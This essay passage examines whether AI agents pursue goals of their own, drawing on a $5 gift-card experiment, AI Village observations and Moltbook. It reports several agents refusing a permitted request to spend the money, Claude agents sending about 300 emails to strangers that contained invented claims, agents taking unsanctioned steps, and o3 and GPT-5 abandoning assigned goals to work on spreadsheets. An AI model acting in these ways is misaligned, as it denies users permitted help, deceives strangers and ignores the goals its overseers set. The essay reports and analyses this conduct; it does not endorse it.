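Giving an agent money seems a more direct way to find out what it wants. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a $5 prepaid card. They said the money was a thank-you present that the agent could use online however it wanted, but added "please spend it". They wrote the study for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the experiment used a real card.

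Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three chose a charity. No agent bought anything for itself. OpenAI's Codex, one of the three that chose a charity, proposed donating to the Wikimedia Foundation and asked the researchers to make the payment. Another filled in a donation form for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and asked for confirmation before submitting it.

The second agent was ChatGPT with access to its memory of the account's owner, a security researcher. It explained that the charity it chose suited his field. With memory turned off, ChatGPT gave the money to Doctors Without Borders. Cesarano and colleagues conclude that the owner's profile influenced the first choice, and the agent's explanation supports this. But they ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

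Nobody had specified a purpose for the donations, but somebody had asked the agents to spend the money, and charity is a safe choice for a model trained to be helpful and harmless. Most of the refusals read like trained caution rather than independence, even though they went against the request. One Claude agent cited a rule against entering card details even with permission, and an agent running MiniMax 2.5 concluded that the gift was a scam. Claude Code had found a draft of the paper in its folder and guessed, partly wrongly, what the researchers were studying.

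Cesarano and colleagues point out that Anthropic has let another Claude agent buy stock and set prices for a small shop. Whether a model spends money therefore depends heavily on how its operator set it up, and a refusal in one setting is weak evidence of what the model would want in another.

### Choosing the means and choosing the end

In 2026, some agents took unsanctioned steps while pursuing an assigned objective, as Shapira and colleagues and others documented. The agents initiated these steps themselves, but the steps weren't purposeless.

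The AI Village had a milder case in 2025. While working to reduce poverty and promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to strangers, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. No person told the agents to write the emails or make things up. But the emails were meant to serve goals the organisers had set, so they are evidence of initiative and poor judgement, not evidence that the agents chose their own goals.

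An agent would show evidence of a self-chosen end if it kept doing something its assigned goal gave it no reason to do. In the village's best example, OpenAI's agents, especially o3 and GPT-5, repeatedly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. This is more informative than anything from the free weeks because the organisers had asked for something else, so a loosely worded message could not have prompted it.

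During a week devoted to computer games, o3 spent its time scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet. This doesn't show that it wanted one, because a strong habit from training would look the same, and so would an agent that was lost. AI Village calls such tendencies "proclivities" and thinks the companies clearly didn't intend them, but faults are also unintended.

### What a complete log would add

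Field observation shows behaviour that a short experiment could miss, such as a habit that persists through several months of contrary instructions. It also shows how people set agents up in practice, often with a timer, a personality file and an owner who sometimes intervenes. But observers usually see an action without seeing what came before it.

Suppose two agents on Moltbook announce the same lobster church in the same words. One agent's owner had typed "start a funny religion" a minute earlier. The other agent had started on its timer, read a thread about crabs shedding their shells and come up with the idea. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need each agent's system prompt, personality and memory files, private messages with its owner, and everything it had read beforehand.

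The AI Village comes closest to providing this. Binksmith announced in *How the AI Village works* that researchers can now download records of more than a year of its agents' activity. They could check whether anyone had mentioned dashboards to DeepSeek before December, or who first proposed the event for 100 people. By contrast, privacy constraints prevent Anthropic from manually inspecting the data behind its usage figures.

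An action could come from training even if a complete log contains no instruction that explains it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in their training data. Someone who found no prompt for o3's spreadsheets would therefore need to start several copies of o3 with empty memories, give them a goal unrelated to spreadsheets, and count how many opened one anyway. If most did, the habit probably came from training. If none did, the investigator would next check the notes that the village's o3 had written to itself.
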